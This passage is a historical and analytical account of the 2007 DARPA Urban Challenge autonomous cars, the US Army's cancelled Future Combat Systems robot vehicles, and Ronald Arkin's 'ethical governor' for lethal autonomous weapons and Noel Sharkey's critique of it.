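Here *p* is the initial penalty, *a* is the time since Boss last saw the blockage and *h* is the time the penalty takes to halve. Suppose the initial penalty equals 20 minutes of driving and halves every ten minutes. After 20 minutes it has fallen to five minutes. If the detour takes six minutes longer than the original road, the planner will now send Boss back to try that road again. If the blockage never cleared, Boss could waste time returning to it.

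The behavioural layer then decided how to drive the chosen route. It kept a gap of one vehicle length for every 10 mph of speed, and it allowed a lane change only if Boss could keep safe distances from the vehicles in the new lane and still reach its next checkpoint.

On a road, the motion planner compared paths shifted left or right of the lane's centre, much as Stanley's had. It simulated each path with a model of the car's steering and acceleration, so the car could follow whichever path the planner picked. In parking areas, where there is no lane to follow, a second planner searched over position, heading and speed. It found a rough path quickly and improved it while time allowed.

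### A four-way stop, from arrival to departure

When Boss approaches a four-way stop, its software gets the locations of the stop lines from its map. Around each line, it draws a zone that reaches three metres back along the lane, with a metre of padding on every side. The software counts a car, including Boss, as having arrived when its front bumper enters a zone.

The software recorded when each zone became occupied instead of following individual cars through the intersection. A tracked car could vanish briefly from the sensor data or show up as several objects, so a method that depended on each car's identity would have lost the order of arrival.

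Suppose the car opposite arrives at 6.0 seconds, Boss at 10.0 and a car on the right at 10.3. When cars arrive almost together, the one on the right should go first, so the software subtracts half a second from the right-hand car's time. This changes it to 9.8 seconds, ahead of Boss. The car opposite leaves, then the car on the right. Boss now has the earliest remaining time, and once the intersection is clear, the behavioural layer sends the motion planner a command to drive through.

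If the cross street has no stop sign, Boss must also find a gap in moving traffic. The gap has to cover the time needed to cross, the delay in Boss's systems and a safety margin. If these are 4, 0.5 and 1 seconds, Boss needs 5.5 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels about 74 metres in that time, slightly more than the range of the roof lidar, so the sensors in the swivelling pods have to detect it. The software also requires the gap to stay open for one second, in case the software has momentarily lost track of a car.

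If it is Boss's turn but a car has stopped just beyond the intersection and is blocking its path, Boss waits 15 seconds. If the car has still not moved, the software penalizes that exit in its route calculations, and the mission planner searches for another route. If it finds none, the parking-area planner searches for a way round the car, using the whole intersection rather than just the normal path through it. If that fails too, the software tries goals progressively farther away, including some that take Boss off the road. As a last resort, if Boss has moved less than a metre in five minutes, it drives to a random point nearby and starts again.

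These recovery routines made Boss unlikely to get stuck for good, though they were often slow. At one stop line in the race, the car ahead pulled away, but a software fault left it in Boss's list of obstacles. After a long delay, Boss made a U-turn and drove an extra 2.7 km to its checkpoint.

### What the spinning lidar added, and how Junior differed

Junior, a Volkswagen Passat, used the same model of roof lidar as Boss. The lidar held 64 lasers, each at a different vertical angle, and spun up to 15 times a second. Unlike Stanley's fixed lasers, it measured the surroundings in every direction with each turn, so the car did not have to move to fill in the map.

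On flat ground, each of the 64 beams traces a ring. Where the ground rises, the rings move closer together, and Junior's software looked for places where they were closer than expected. Suppose the sensor is two metres high and two neighbouring beams point 5.0 and 5.4 degrees downward. On flat ground they land 22.9 and 21.2 metres away, 1.7 metres apart. If there is a 15 cm kerb at 21.5 metres, the upper beam hits its face, and the readings are about 0.3 metres apart. Their heights differ by just 12 cm, which the sensor's errors could hide. Both readings also come from almost the same moment, so the pose drift that gave Stanley false obstacles has little time to build up.

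The lidar had blind spots behind the car and close to its sides, which Junior covered with other lasers. Urmson and colleagues found the lidar's angular resolution too coarse at long range and thought no single sensor then available was good enough for driving in towns.

Junior found moving objects by comparing lidar scans taken a short time apart. It reduced each scan to a flat outline showing the nearest obstacle in each direction. An obstacle that appeared in one outline where the other showed empty space was evidence of movement. The software then tested many guesses about the object's size, position and speed, and usually had a reliable track within three sightings.

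In ordinary driving, Junior chose lanes as part of choosing its path, with no separate layer for the decision. Its route planner included the chance that a lane change would fail because another car was in the way. Suppose a car must move right before a turn, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and missing the turn adds two minutes. With one attempt left, the expected delay is 0.9 × 120, or 108 seconds. With ten left, the chance that all fail is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent, and the expected delay is 42 seconds. Junior therefore tended to change lanes early. For each possible path ahead, the software added the time needed to drive it to the expected time from its end to the checkpoint, and chose the path with the lowest total. Junior used the same calculation to decide whether to pass a slow car and whether to steer round a parked one.

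At four-way stops, Junior detected which stop lines had cars waiting when it arrived and let those cars go first. Like Boss, it needed separate rules for getting unstuck, but it hardly used them in the race because DARPA repeatedly paused it during traffic jams. Montemerlo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether Junior or its rivals would have behaved sensibly in lasting congestion.

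Junior did not hit anything, but it once turned uncomfortably close in front of a robot travelling at 20 mph, and DARPA's staff stopped the other vehicle. Junior's builders had reduced the required gap after the car was too cautious in qualifying, and later concluded that the new gap was too small for faster traffic.

### The MIT and Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's vehicle, Talos, ran into Cornell's, Skynet, at low speed. Both vehicles had minor scrapes and finished the race. The two teams then combined their logs and analysed the crash together, so their account covers both vehicles' software.

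Skynet was turning onto a one-way road beside concrete barriers. Its software had joined the map's points with straight lines, which cut off part of the lane on this sharp bend, and the barriers took up much of the rest. Small sensor errors then made the turn look impossible, so Skynet kept braking. It detected an obstacle that wasn't there for about two seconds, and backed up towards the stop line.

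Talos should have waited behind the car that DARPA had assigned to follow Skynet. A bug had made the lane three metres too wide in Talos's map, so Talos drove past that car and up to the intersection. It detected no traffic to give way to and started to drive around Skynet on the left.

Talos's software treated an object as moving only if its speed exceeded 3 m/s, because the car's own motion could make walls and parked cars seem to move slowly. Skynet started forward again at about 1.5 m/s, so Talos treated it as a group of stationary objects, did not predict where it would go, and turned right across its front to enter the lane. Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside its lane, and the sensors on that side could not measure speed. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before impact. About half a second before impact, Talos detected that its path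 was blocked, but it could not stop in time.

Fletcher and colleagues identified seven causes of the collision. They regarded only the lane-width fault as a simple bug and the others as the result of difficult compromises. A lower speed threshold, for example, would have let Talos detect Skynet's movement but also filled the map with false moving cars. MIT had tried recognising vehicles by size and position, but in an earlier test the software lost track of a waiting car, found it again and treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn.

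A human driver would have avoided the crash without measuring Skynet's speed, because people expect an occupied car in an intersection to move. Talos could not represent that expectation. It had already collided with Caroline, a German entry, after it also classified that car, which was approaching slowly, as stationary. Urmson and colleagues counted only one collision between vehicles in the race. Fletcher and colleagues listed two, along with five close calls, and their count is more convincing because they give the time, place and course of each incident.

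### How far the result carries to a battlefield

The finishers showed that a vehicle could handle ordinary traffic for several hours in a place its builders had mapped in advance. Stanford's team spent three hours correcting DARPA's map against an aerial photograph and added about 400 points to the original 629. An army might manage this for a supply route behind its own lines, but in a town under bombardment the map could be wrong by the next morning. Boss could plan round a blocked street, but it relied on the rest of the map to find another route.

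Boss's satellite positioning failed just before the race started, most likely because a giant television screen nearby interfered with the signal. DARPA switched the screen off and the team restarted the receivers. In war, an enemy would keep jamming the signal. Boss's test with capped antennas suggests that the vehicle could have driven several kilometres without a signal, but only with an accurate map and on roads with painted lines.

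The software also depended on other drivers behaving predictably. Boss's software relied on cars following their lanes and taking turns at stop signs, and nobody on the course was trying to exploit this. In qualifying, Boss was delayed for about a minute because its software treated dust the vehicle had raised as solid. Someone who wanted to stop such a vehicle could probably have used dust or a few barrels. Someone who knew Talos's speed threshold could have edged a truck into its path. Fletcher and colleagues suggested that cars might avoid collisions by broadcasting their intentions, but noted that this would not help if the other side refused to cooperate.

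The course had no pedestrians or cyclists, so the race did not test whether the vehicles could drive safely among people, let alone tell a soldier from a civilian.

A DARPA staff member also followed each robot in a car and could pause the robot or shut off its engine by radio. DARPA paused Junior for a total of 78 minutes, though Junior was never at fault. This arrangement required a supervisor for each robot, so it would not work for an army that wanted one soldier to oversee many vehicles.

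The best evidence for military use is how rarely Boss might have needed help. Urmson and colleagues identified three occasions when it could usefully have asked a person for help, about one every 80 minutes. The rate in the Army's trials of 2002 and 2003 was one every 20 minutes, though those vehicles were crossing open country.

Many of the engineers moved on to civilian self-driving cars. Chris Urmson of the Boss team and Sebastian Thrun of the Junior team both joined the project that Google started in 2009. That project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

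## Combat vehicles the US Army planned, 2003 to 2011

While DARPA was running its races, the Army was designing its own driverless vehicles, some armed with guns and missiles. They were part of Future Combat Systems (FCS), a programme to equip a lighter army with new crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and missiles, connected by a single radio network. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, followed the programme closely. Its *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) put the programme's cost at $108 billion and the start of full development in May 2003.

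The network was supposed to make up for thinner armour. A crew that knew where the enemy was could avoid it or shoot first, and unmanned vehicles would do much of the scouting. By the end of 2011 the Army had cancelled all the programme's driverless combat vehicles, none of which had got beyond development.

### The planned vehicles

The smallest ground robot in FCS weighed about 30 pounds and travelled in a soldier's backpack. It would explore tunnels, sewers and caves, and it carried no weapon. The larger robots were the six-wheeled Multifunctional Utility/Logistics and Equipment vehicle (MULE), which had three versions, and the heavier Armed Robotic Vehicle (ARV), which had two.

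| Vehicle | Planned weight | Job | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULE, transport | 2.5 to 3.5 tons | Carry 1,900 to 2,400 pounds of kit behind infantry squads | None |
| MULE, countermine | 2.5 to 3.5 tons | Find, mark and neutralise anti-tank mines | None |
| MULE, armed (ARV-Assault-Light) | 2.5 to 3.5 tons | Support infantry on foot | Machine gun, two Javelin missiles |
| ARV, assault | 5 to 10 tons | Support attacks with direct fire | 30 mm gun, four anti-tank missiles |
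| ARV, reconnaissance | 5 to 10 tons | Scout and locate targets | None |

The jobs come from the U.S. Army's *Future Combat System (Brigade Combat Team)* (2006), an overview of the whole programme. In 2004, *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, from the Pentagon's test office, listed a .50 calibre machine gun for the armed MULE. By 2008 the design had the lighter M240, which fires rifle-calibre rounds. The MULE's weight rose from 2.5 tons in the 2006 overview to 3.5 tons in 2010.

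In 2004 the Army wanted about 1,200 MULEs, some 300 of them armed, and 675 of the larger ARVs. The ARVs would cost about $5 million each without weapons or sensors, or $3.4 billion for the fleet. The Army had already deferred them once because it could not afford them, then brought them back. Defense Update's *Armed Robotic Vehicle (ARV)* reported that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, planned to test prototypes in 2010, with brigades receiving the vehicle between 2012 and 2014. The Army deferred the ARV again in 2007 and did not revive it.

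The MULE got further. Lockheed Martin built an engineering model, which towed a five-ton truck and went through a year of testing. In *Multifunctional Utility/Logistics and Equipment (MULE) Vehicle Will Improve Soldier Mobility*, Byers (2008) expected the MULE to be commonplace in every brigade within 20 years. He was an Army major and an assistant manager of the programme, so his forecast was partly advocacy.

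### Driving sensors and targeting sensors

Both families would have used the same navigation kit, the Autonomous Navigation System (ANS), made by General Dynamics Robotic Systems. The kit had to suit 13 types of vehicle, because the Army also wanted it for nine types of crewed vehicle, so that they could follow the vehicle in front without anyone steering.

The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (February 2010) contains the most detailed description of the armed MULE's equipment. For driving, the vehicle had a unit that combined lidar with a camera, a separate camera unit, a short-wavelength radar, and a satellite receiver paired with motion sensors. The radar could track objects through rain, smoke and fog, and gave early warning of fast-approaching vehicles. A computer used the sensor data to plan a path, then set the vehicle's speed and how sharply it turned.

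For targeting, the vehicle had medium-range thermal and daylight cameras and a laser rangefinder, with software to track a target and mark it with a laser. It also had an acoustic sensor and a target-acquisition package that included "aided target recognition", which assists an operator.

The satellite receiver and motion sensors served both purposes. A rangefinder measures only the distance to a target, so the vehicle also needs its own position and orientation to work out where the target is on a map. If its heading estimate is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of a target 2,000 metres away is off by 2,000 × tan(1°), or about 35 metres, even if the range is perfect. That error would matter little to a soldier aiming the vehicle's own gun through its camera, but a great deal if the vehicle sent the coordinates to artillery. Byers expected the MULE to be used in this second way,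 with other weapons on the network acting on what it detected so that the platoon could avoid a close fight.

The navigation software allowed a soldier to drive the vehicle remotely, give it waypoints and leave it to avoid obstacles between them, or have it follow another vehicle. In fiscal year 2009 engineers ran convoys of up to three vehicles at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They also tried to detect people at night and to detect ditches, which the Army's vehicles had been unable to handle in the 1990s. The budget document lists these exercises but not their results.

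### Where the human approval lay

The same document lists the functions the armed MULE's weapons software would need. They include arming the weapon and making it safe, selecting it, aiming, firing, checking fire (a temporary halt) and ending the engagement. Others would display video from the Javelin, measure range, track the target, correct for weather and "deconflict fires" (keep friendly forces out of the way of one another's shots).

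The list does not put these functions in order, but the sequence probably starts with the recognition software marking a possible target in the camera picture. A soldier would then look at the picture, decide what it shows, and measure the range. Next, the soldier would choose the gun or a missile, arm it, check that no friendly troops are in danger, aim and fire. A Javelin steers itself to the target it locked onto before launch, so the soldier's last decision comes at launch, whereas a soldier firing the machine gun can stop between bursts.

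The list doesn't specify who has to approve a shot, but the evidence suggests a human in the loop. The recognition software was "aided", not automatic, and the machine gun sat on a remote operating kit. Under the early plan for the larger ARV, an operator on foot or in a crewed vehicle would also fire its weapons by remote control.

Other plans left more room for automation. In its 2006 overview, the U.S. Army promised network software with "full control and autonomy of unmanned systems and payloads" and the ability to change the level of automation during an operation. A payload can be a weapon. Two goals in the Pentagon's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* were to increase automation, up to whatever level military users thought appropriate for each machine, and to establish standard "positive control measures" for unmanned systems and their weapons. Neither goal required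 a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon did not adopt a specific policy on autonomy in weapons until 2012.

The Intelligent Munitions System, a field of scattered munitions with their own sensors, was the part of FCS closest to an autonomous weapon. After landing, the munitions would determine their location, form a network and report their position. A commander could arm the field, switch it off to let friendly troops pass and arm it again. Its listed missions included engaging enemy forces directly. If arming the field was the last human decision before an attack, the system would have met the later definition of an autonomous weapon, even though it was not a vehicle. The overview described it as under the "positive control" of the command software, which does not establish whether a person had to approve each detonation.

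The question of approval remained theoretical for the MULE because the Army wrote the driving software first and left weapons control for a second phase, which was still being planned in early 2010. By then, engineers had fired the machine gun with its remote kit and launched one live Javelin from the missile pod, but the pod was on a test fixture, not a vehicle. The test office had warned in 2004 that nobody had worked out what a vehicle should do when it lost contact with its operator, or how it would avoid attacking its own side. There were also no agreed methods for testing such behaviour.

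### Crusher and SWORDS

Two other projects produced working machines in these years. Crusher could drive itself across rough country, and SWORDS carried a gun, but neither did both.

Carnegie Mellon University built Crusher for DARPA and unveiled it in 2006. It had six wheels, electric motors, a diesel generator and no place for a driver, and at about 6.5 tons it was in the same weight class as the larger ARV. Crusher had to cross open country, whereas the races had mostly kept to roads and tracks, so its software had to judge which ground was worth driving over. It could climb over obstacles that would have stopped Stanley, and software that treated everything tall as a barrier would have made little use of that ability.

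Its builders approached this partly by having the software learn from routes that people chose. Suppose a person plans a 30-metre detour over bare ground instead of going straight through 10 metres of brush. If bare ground carries a penalty of one point per metre, the detour totals 30 points, so brush must carry more than three points per metre for the choice to make sense. A program can collect many such examples and adjust the penalty for each kind of ground until its routes resemble the human ones. Engineers then do not have to guess how much worse brush is than gravel. The method depends on good examples and provides little guidance on kinds of ground that no person has demonstrated.

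SWORDS was a Talon, a small tracked bomb-disposal robot, fitted with a machine gun. In October 2006, the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Leveraging Technology Today* still listed it as a "weaponized small robot" in development. The Army sent it to Iraq the following year. Press reports at the time said that three were sent and that they had not fired in combat. A soldier steered the robot, aimed the gun and fired it from a control unit, so SWORDS raised no question about machines choosing targets.

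Unarmed robots of the same size were far more useful. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, ground robots had dealt with more than 11,000 suspected or actual roadside bombs by October 2006. Two years later the Pentagon counted over 30,000 missions and more than 15,000 bombs found or neutralised. These robots were mostly teleoperated from close by and did not need to keep up with a column of vehicles.

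### Technology, cost and roadside bombs

The Army had begun full development of FCS before much of its technology was ready. On the Pentagon's nine-point readiness scale, level 6 means that a prototype has worked in a setting that resembles real use. In the Army's reply to a critical GAO assessment, reported by DefenceTalk, a general named Thompson said that 35 of the programme's 44 key technologies had reached level 6. He offered the figure as evidence that the technology was on track, but it also means that nine technologies, about a fifth, were still below that level years after development began.

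Thompson put the total cost at about $159 billion, 47 percent above the 2005 figure. He estimated the true overrun at 6.5 percent of the total, or about $10 billion, and said he could not explain GAO's figure of $21 billion. Some of the growth came from inflation, larger orders and four restructurings of the programme. The Army had chosen the larger orders, but a programme that needed four restructurings was probably badly planned at the start.

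Roadside bombs, the leading cause of coalition casualties in Iraq, did more to weaken the case for FCS. Its central idea was that better information could protect light vehicles, but information offers no protection from a bomb that nobody has detected. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the crewed vehicles, arguing that their designers had relied on information to compensate for thin armour and had not absorbed the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. In a memorandum of 23 June 2009, the Pentagon ended FCS as a single programme and told the Army to divide what was left into smaller ones. The Congressional Research Service (2009) examined the savings from ending the crewed vehicles as part of the 2010 budget request.

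The same bombs were a good argument for robots, but the robot programs were set back too. Nine of the 13 vehicles meant to carry the navigation kit were cancelled at once. The Army then dropped the transport and mine-clearing MULEs. Its own budget document dates this to January 2010, although GAO's later timeline puts it in 2009. The Army kept the version armed with missiles, even though it was losing soldiers mainly to buried explosives.

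The armed MULE briefly looked secure in February 2010, when the Army requested $250 million to develop ground robots in fiscal year 2011, twice the amount for 2010. It also expected to spend about $2.5 billion buying the next batch of robots between 2012 and 2015. Later in 2010, the Army replaced the armed MULE with a plan for a Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, a common chassis that could carry weapons, sensors or bomb-clearing equipment. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) still described this change as pending in February 2011. By early August, StrategyPage's *Logistics* (2011) reported that all work on the MULE had ended. The Army also cancelled the new vehicle and the navigation kit in 2011.

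### Cancelling the navigation kit

GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) reports that the Army and the manufacturer agreed that about 90 percent of the kit's hardware and 75 percent of its software was complete. The manufacturer had demonstrated the kit on nine different vehicles, none from FCS because no FCS vehicles were available. On varied terrain, the kit avoided obstacles and followed a route or another vehicle, but only at moderate speeds. GAO did not report how often a person had to step in, so the demonstrations cannot be compared with the Army's trials of 2002 and 2003. The kit had not reached independent testing, in which people other than the builder and the sponsor set the conditions.

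The kit was further from completion than the percentages imply. The unfinished software covered driving at the required higher speeds and safely following a soldier on foot. A faster vehicle must detect obstacles earlier, as Stanley's builders had found. A vehicle following a soldier must track one person among bushes and other people without running anybody over. The missing quarter therefore included the ability that the transport MULE needed most, because its main job had been to follow infantry squads.

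Before deciding, the Army asked a "Red Team" of robotics experts to compare the kit with six alternatives, including military supply vehicles and Google's self-driving car. The team concluded that the kit offered nothing unique in basic navigation and that further investment was not justified. But the team had only ten days, held no field trials and did not use test data. It relied on what its members already knew about each system's demonstrations.

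The conclusion holds for predictable settings such as roads. It is weaker for the battlefield, because the commercial systems had driven almost entirely on pavement, while the Army's kit had worked off road. The cost comparison is also weak. Google's system would cost an estimated $150,000, against $250,000 for the Army's, but the Army's price included protection against shock and electromagnetic interference, and enough sensors for the vehicle to reverse as fast as it drove forward. These requirements came from FCS, and the Army had told the manufacturer to keep following them after FCS ended. The Red Team's five measures did not take them into account.

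The Red Team's other reason was that the Army had no approved requirement for such a vehicle. The Army was partly responsible for this, because it had abandoned the FCS requirements along with the programme. It tried to approve new ones for the Multi-Mission vehicle but failed, at least in part because users kept changing their priorities. Commanders had sent urgent requests for robots to counter roadside bombs, but officials ranked other needs higher, in part because the sensors for finding bombs were immature. Without working sensors, a self-driving vehicle was of limited use against buried bombs.

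The manufacturer offered to finish the work already under way for $35 million, but the Army declined. The Army expected the two cancellations to free about $2.5 billion over fiscal years 2013 to 2017.

### The 2015 goal

How badly the Army missed Congress's one-third goal for 2015 depends partly on which vehicles one counts. In its 2007 roadmap, the Department of Defense applied the goal only to FCS ground combat vehicles. On that reading the goal was conceivable, since the Army planned to fully equip one brigade with FCS by 2014. After 2009 that reading made no sense, because there was no FCS fleet.

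If the goal covered the whole Army, it could not have been met even on the original schedule. The U.S. Army (2007) planned to deliver new FCS equipment to six brigades a year until all 76 had it, which would take almost 13 years. Testing of the batch that included the armed MULE would begin only in fiscal year 2012. Even if deliveries had started on the first day of that fiscal year, in October 2011, about 25 brigades would have had the vehicle by the end of 2015, and they would still have had their crewed vehicles.

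In August 2012, GAO found only research projects and no approved requirement for an autonomous ground vehicle. One project, the Squad Mission Support System, had just finished testing in Afghanistan. Another was due to be cancelled after a safety test. Most were much less developed than the navigation kit the Army had just abandoned. The deadline was less than three and a half years away, and a normal military purchase takes at least several years. In 2015, the Army had small, mostly teleoperated robots for bomb disposal and reconnaissance, but no unmanned combat vehicles in its brigades.

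## Could a machine obey the laws of war? Arkin's proposal and its critics

While the Army was designing its armed vehicles, the Army Research Office was funding Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to study whether software could decide lawfully when to fire. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin 2014) lists the Demo II vehicles and a Future Combat Systems communications project among his earlier military work. Arkin argues, in a 2007 technical report and at greater length in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers currently do.

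Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack without a person starting or confirming the attack. He says a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because a person gives the robot its mission. In the usual terminology, such a robot has at most a human on the loop.

### Why a robot might do better

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. This works best when the robot is alone, because waiting also endangers any soldiers beside it. Commanders might also be reluctant to leave an expensive vehicle under fire. The Army's larger armed vehicle would have cost $5 million before weapons and sensors.

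His second reason is that fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead soldiers to commit crimes, and robots have none of these. He also thinks stress makes people ignore information that contradicts what they expect to see. Software isn't affected by stress, but it can have fixed assumptions. MIT's Talos hit another car because its software treated anything slow as stationary.

Robots might also have better sensors than soldiers and combine information from more sources. A robot working beside soldiers could record what they did and report violations. Arkin acknowledged that even people find it hard to tell whether a target is legitimate, but he thought robots could eventually do better, "despite the current state of the art".

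### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers' conduct could be improved is a survey of American troops in Iraq, reported in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and also held focus groups (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The survey was the first in the series to ask about ethical conduct.

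*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers beside those of 2,195 soldiers the Army surveyed in 2007. Rules of engagement are orders on when troops may use force.

| Soldiers' answer | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
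| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of my unit ignore the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that fewer than half of the troops agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and that 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

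HuffPost reported that slightly more than half of the soldiers would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, and Arkin used a similar figure, but Warner and colleagues count 581 of 1,320, or 44 percent. By either figure, a large share of soldiers did not say they would report a comrade.

The survey supports Arkin's view that emotion contributes to misconduct. Harben reports that soldiers with high levels of anger or combat exposure, or signs of a mental health problem, were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants. But officials told reporters they had chosen the units with the most combat exposure, so the percentages do not describe the whole force. Some troops may also have hidden what they did, even in an anonymous survey.

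A more serious problem for Arkin is that the survey has little data on unlawful shooting. Soldiers admitted to insults, blows and damage to property, which an armed robot on patrol would have little occasion to commit. The survey therefore gives no rate of unlawful attacks for a robot to beat, and no information about robots.

Soldiers' conduct can also improve. After the 2007 survey, a division in Iraq gave its troops a 60-to-90-minute session in which their own leaders discussed film clips about ethical dilemmas. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 afterwards. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report mistreatment rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may just have learned which answer their leaders wanted.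 Still, a robot that behaved better than the soldiers of 2006 would not necessarily behave better than soldiers who had received this kind of training.

Some misconduct starts with leaders. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, blamed the troops' confusion about the treatment of prisoners on senior civilian leaders who had told commanders to "take the gloves off". A robot would not act out of anger, but it would still follow whatever rules those leaders approved.

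### How the ethical governor works

Arkin proposed to make a robot obey the law with a component he called the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the controls that carry them out. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes from the conclusion of Arkin's 2007 report, where he called these first steps "very preliminary". Arkin and his colleagues later built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone, though the design does not depend on the type of vehicle.

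Let *P* be the set of all actions the robot could take. Some of these are lethal, and some of the lethal ones are unethical, which here means that they violate the law of war or the rules of engagement. The governor must stop every action in that last group. It replaces a forbidden shot with a null response, meaning no attack, and in the prototype the drone then simply continued its mission. In outline, it lets the robot fire only if

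λ ≥ τ, every *F* is false, at least one *O* is true, and an acceptable way to attack exists.

Here λ is the recognition software's certainty about what the target is, and τ is a threshold that people set before the mission. Each *F* describes a situation in which firing is prohibited, and each *O* describes one in which the rules of engagement require it.

Suppose the software identifies a vehicle as an enemy truck with 90 percent certainty and the threshold is 95 percent. The robot may not fire, but it can move closer and look again. If the certainty rises to 97 percent, the governor checks the constraints. It first turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a medical facility".

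It then checks the prohibitions. Each is a short record containing its legal source, a description for the operator, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. One formula prohibits firing if the software has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The software blocks the shot if even one prohibition applies.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation. Without one, the robot holds its fire even against a lawful target. This is stricter than the law of war, which allows attacks on enemy forces but does not require them. The more broadly people write the obligations, the less restraint this rule adds, and one obligation in the prototype simply required the robot to engage enemy convoys.

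The last step is the proportionality calculation. The governor begins with the weapon most likely to succeed and tries different release positions. For each position that violates no prohibition, it estimates building damage and casualties, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. It then checks whether that harm is acceptable for the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The prototype allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

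### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In one of the team's scenarios, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a permitted attack zone. A hospital lies to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy's importance is level 2, so the governor may allow only low collateral damage.

The software has identified the convoy, no rule prohibits attacking it, and the rule about enemy convoys requires an attack. The governor therefore moves on to choosing a weapon. The team had invented figures for each weapon. Against a small convoy, a guided bomb had a 90 percent chance of success and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance of success and could harm civilians within 20 feet.

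The governor starts with the bomb. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because the law prohibits this, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a level 2 target. It finds a position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor classifies this as low damage and permits the attack.

The result follows the team's rules but reveals a weakness in the method. The governor looks for the least harmful way to use one weapon and stops as soon as it finds an acceptable one, so it never evaluates the missiles. If four Hellfires each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), perhaps without harming anyone in the taxi. A commander would have to decide whether raising the chance of success from 59 to 90 percent justifies the danger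 to those people, a comparison the software does not make.

In the other published scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack. The legal rule the team cited forbids attacks on cultural property, but the team's formula forbids attacks on anyone near such property. The formula is more restrictive than the rule, and the difference shows that somebody has to interpret the law before a program can apply it.

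### The operator's override

People can override the governor by changing which constraints are active. Constraints based on the law of war are stored in long-term memory and require permission from two people to change, while those for a single mission are easier to change. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a prototype "responsibility advisor", a companion program that briefs the operator before a mission, and examine the implications of overrides.

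An override that stops an attack poses little problem, since it only adds restraint. But if operators can also override the robot to take a forbidden shot, it obeys the law only as long as they want it to. As a safeguard, Arkin explains in an article by Hyman, the system would send a message to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. This works only if the lawyers are independent and willing to act, and their review may change nothing if commanders themselves want the illegal attack.

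### Civilians, surrender and the wounded

Arkin's team acknowledged that its work rested on a major assumption, that a machine will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and one of Arkin's most persistent critics, rejects this assumption. He believes robots lack three things needed to distinguish fighters from civilians.

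Autonomous weapons have sensors and vision software that can detect a person but cannot reliably tell what kind of person it is. They also lack a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives software nothing to measure. And they lack the understanding of human behaviour that people use to work out what someone is doing. Better cameras would help only with the first of these problems.

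The software may correctly identify a farmer guarding his goats as a man with a rifle, with 97 percent confidence, but carrying a rifle does not make him a fighter. The governor's threshold protects him only if λ measures the probability that he is a lawful target. Nobody has shown how to calculate that probability from a camera image in a war where fighters dress like farmers.

Surrender and injury make the problem harder because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. A fighter may raise his hands, wave a cloth, or drop his rifle because he has been hit. Another may lie still to ambush whoever approaches. The governor's program has a branch that reclassifies a surrendered or wounded enemy as a non-combatant and sends friendly forces a request to take the person prisoner. But the branch needs other software to recognise the surrender, and neither published scenario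 tests it.

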